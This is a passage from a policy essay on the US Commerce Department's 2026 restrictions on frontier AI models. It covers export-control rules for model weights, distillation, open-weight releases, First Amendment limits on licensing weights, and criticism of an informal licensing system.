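Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the law already tolerates slow extraction from object code, and according to the essay, there is no reason to treat distillation differently. A limit on suspiciously heavy use would also address distillation without restricting ordinary foreign users.

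The legal case for restricting access was strongest for Anthropic's foreign researchers, because anyone who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology. These researchers were also among the first people Lutnick exempted.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some sanctions. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, which ended the restriction but left the argument unresolved.

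### What export law can do about published weights

US export rules generally do not apply to published technology or software. The government kept this exemption in its January 2025 rule on model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered only closed models trained with at least 10^26 computer operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to a laboratory in Brazil, unless it had already published them.

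The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone released a stronger open-weight model. This made the rule a test of marginal risk, with the same kind of moving baseline that Moonshot later relied on for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that privately improved an open-weight model would have come under the rule only if its extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

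A practical reason for leaving published weights alone is that a letter from Lutnick could not withdraw them. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after the directive. Lawfare called the release the market's reply, though Z.AI must have been preparing it for longer than a day. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

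The clearest such point is before publication, while one company holds the only copies. Another is hardware, since the United States already restricted exports of the advanced chips that very large models need. But a group without chips can rent them in another country unless the rules also cover rental.

A government could also require developers of open models to identify everyone who downloads them. A Just Security article objects that this would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. The requirement would also be as easy to evade as Meta's gate for LLaMA. According to another Just Security article, leading models can probably produce technical information that export law already controls, such as details of weapons, regardless of how the law treats their weights. A company hosting a model could try to block those answers for foreign users, but no company can filter the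 output of a downloaded copy.

### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for officials to require people to get permission before publishing. Whether model weights count as speech is unsettled. Nobody reads them for their message, and a computer runs them much as it runs any machine code. But researchers publish and study them, and their main use is often to produce text.

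Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts consider weights to be speech. This is prudent because courts could take years to decide and might strike down a licensing law without such protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

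The protections might resemble those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to keep a film banned, and to prove that the ban was justified. The June directive would have failed all three requirements, because it applied "until further notice", gave no reasons and left it to others to sue.

Quick decisions are riskier with model weights than with films, because if officials miss a deadline and a developer publishes a dangerous model, no one can recall it. A court that lifts a ban too late only delays the public's access. A licensing law could allow a short, fixed delay while a judge looks at the evidence, but lawmakers would have to accept that courts will lift some bans too late and that developers will publish some dangerous models.

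Hate speech makes the constitutional problem harder. An agency doesn't have to judge anyone's opinions to test whether a model can break into a practice network, but to refuse a licence for GPT-4chan, it would have to object to the views in the model's output. Most hateful speech is legal in the United States, so an American licensing system would probably have to leave decisions about releasing such models to developers and hosts.

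The same worry applies to hosted models. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers lawful expression. An official who can delay a product worth billions can get a company to change what its model says without a censorship law.

### A licensing system in practice

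Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare), calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had made the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). He argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but the government ended up deciding what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI received a request two weeks after Anthropic had lost its two best models to an order, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt the company.

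Lutnick's own words support this reading. According to Paubox, he wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The main evidence against it is that the restrictions were brief and that OpenAI described its cooperation as a temporary step. Conner's description seems right for June and July, since a company in OpenAI's position could not easily have refused. Conner also suggests that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, though he does not claim that this has happened.

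The administration gave its reasons mostly in general terms. A Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the talks had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Preventing foreign hackers from using a powerful model is a good reason to restrict it, and the government may know things about those hackers that no company does. But the statements did not specify what result a developer's model had to achieve or what would get a customer onto the list.

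Members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June to object to what they called a "significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were choosing who got access company by company, with no law or oversight. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed Fable's return but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

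Few of these critics want the state to stay out entirely. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional right to overrule the decision. This is close to what Anthropic asked for on the day the government restricted its models. An official process could be fairer than letting companies choose who gets access, because companies have products to sell and competitors to think about. But the process would have to be public, or refused applicants would be no better off than under a company's private judgement.

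The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress noted that several senators had written to ask for information about it. In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models it covered, who had access to the framework itself, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute because it tests American models before and after release.
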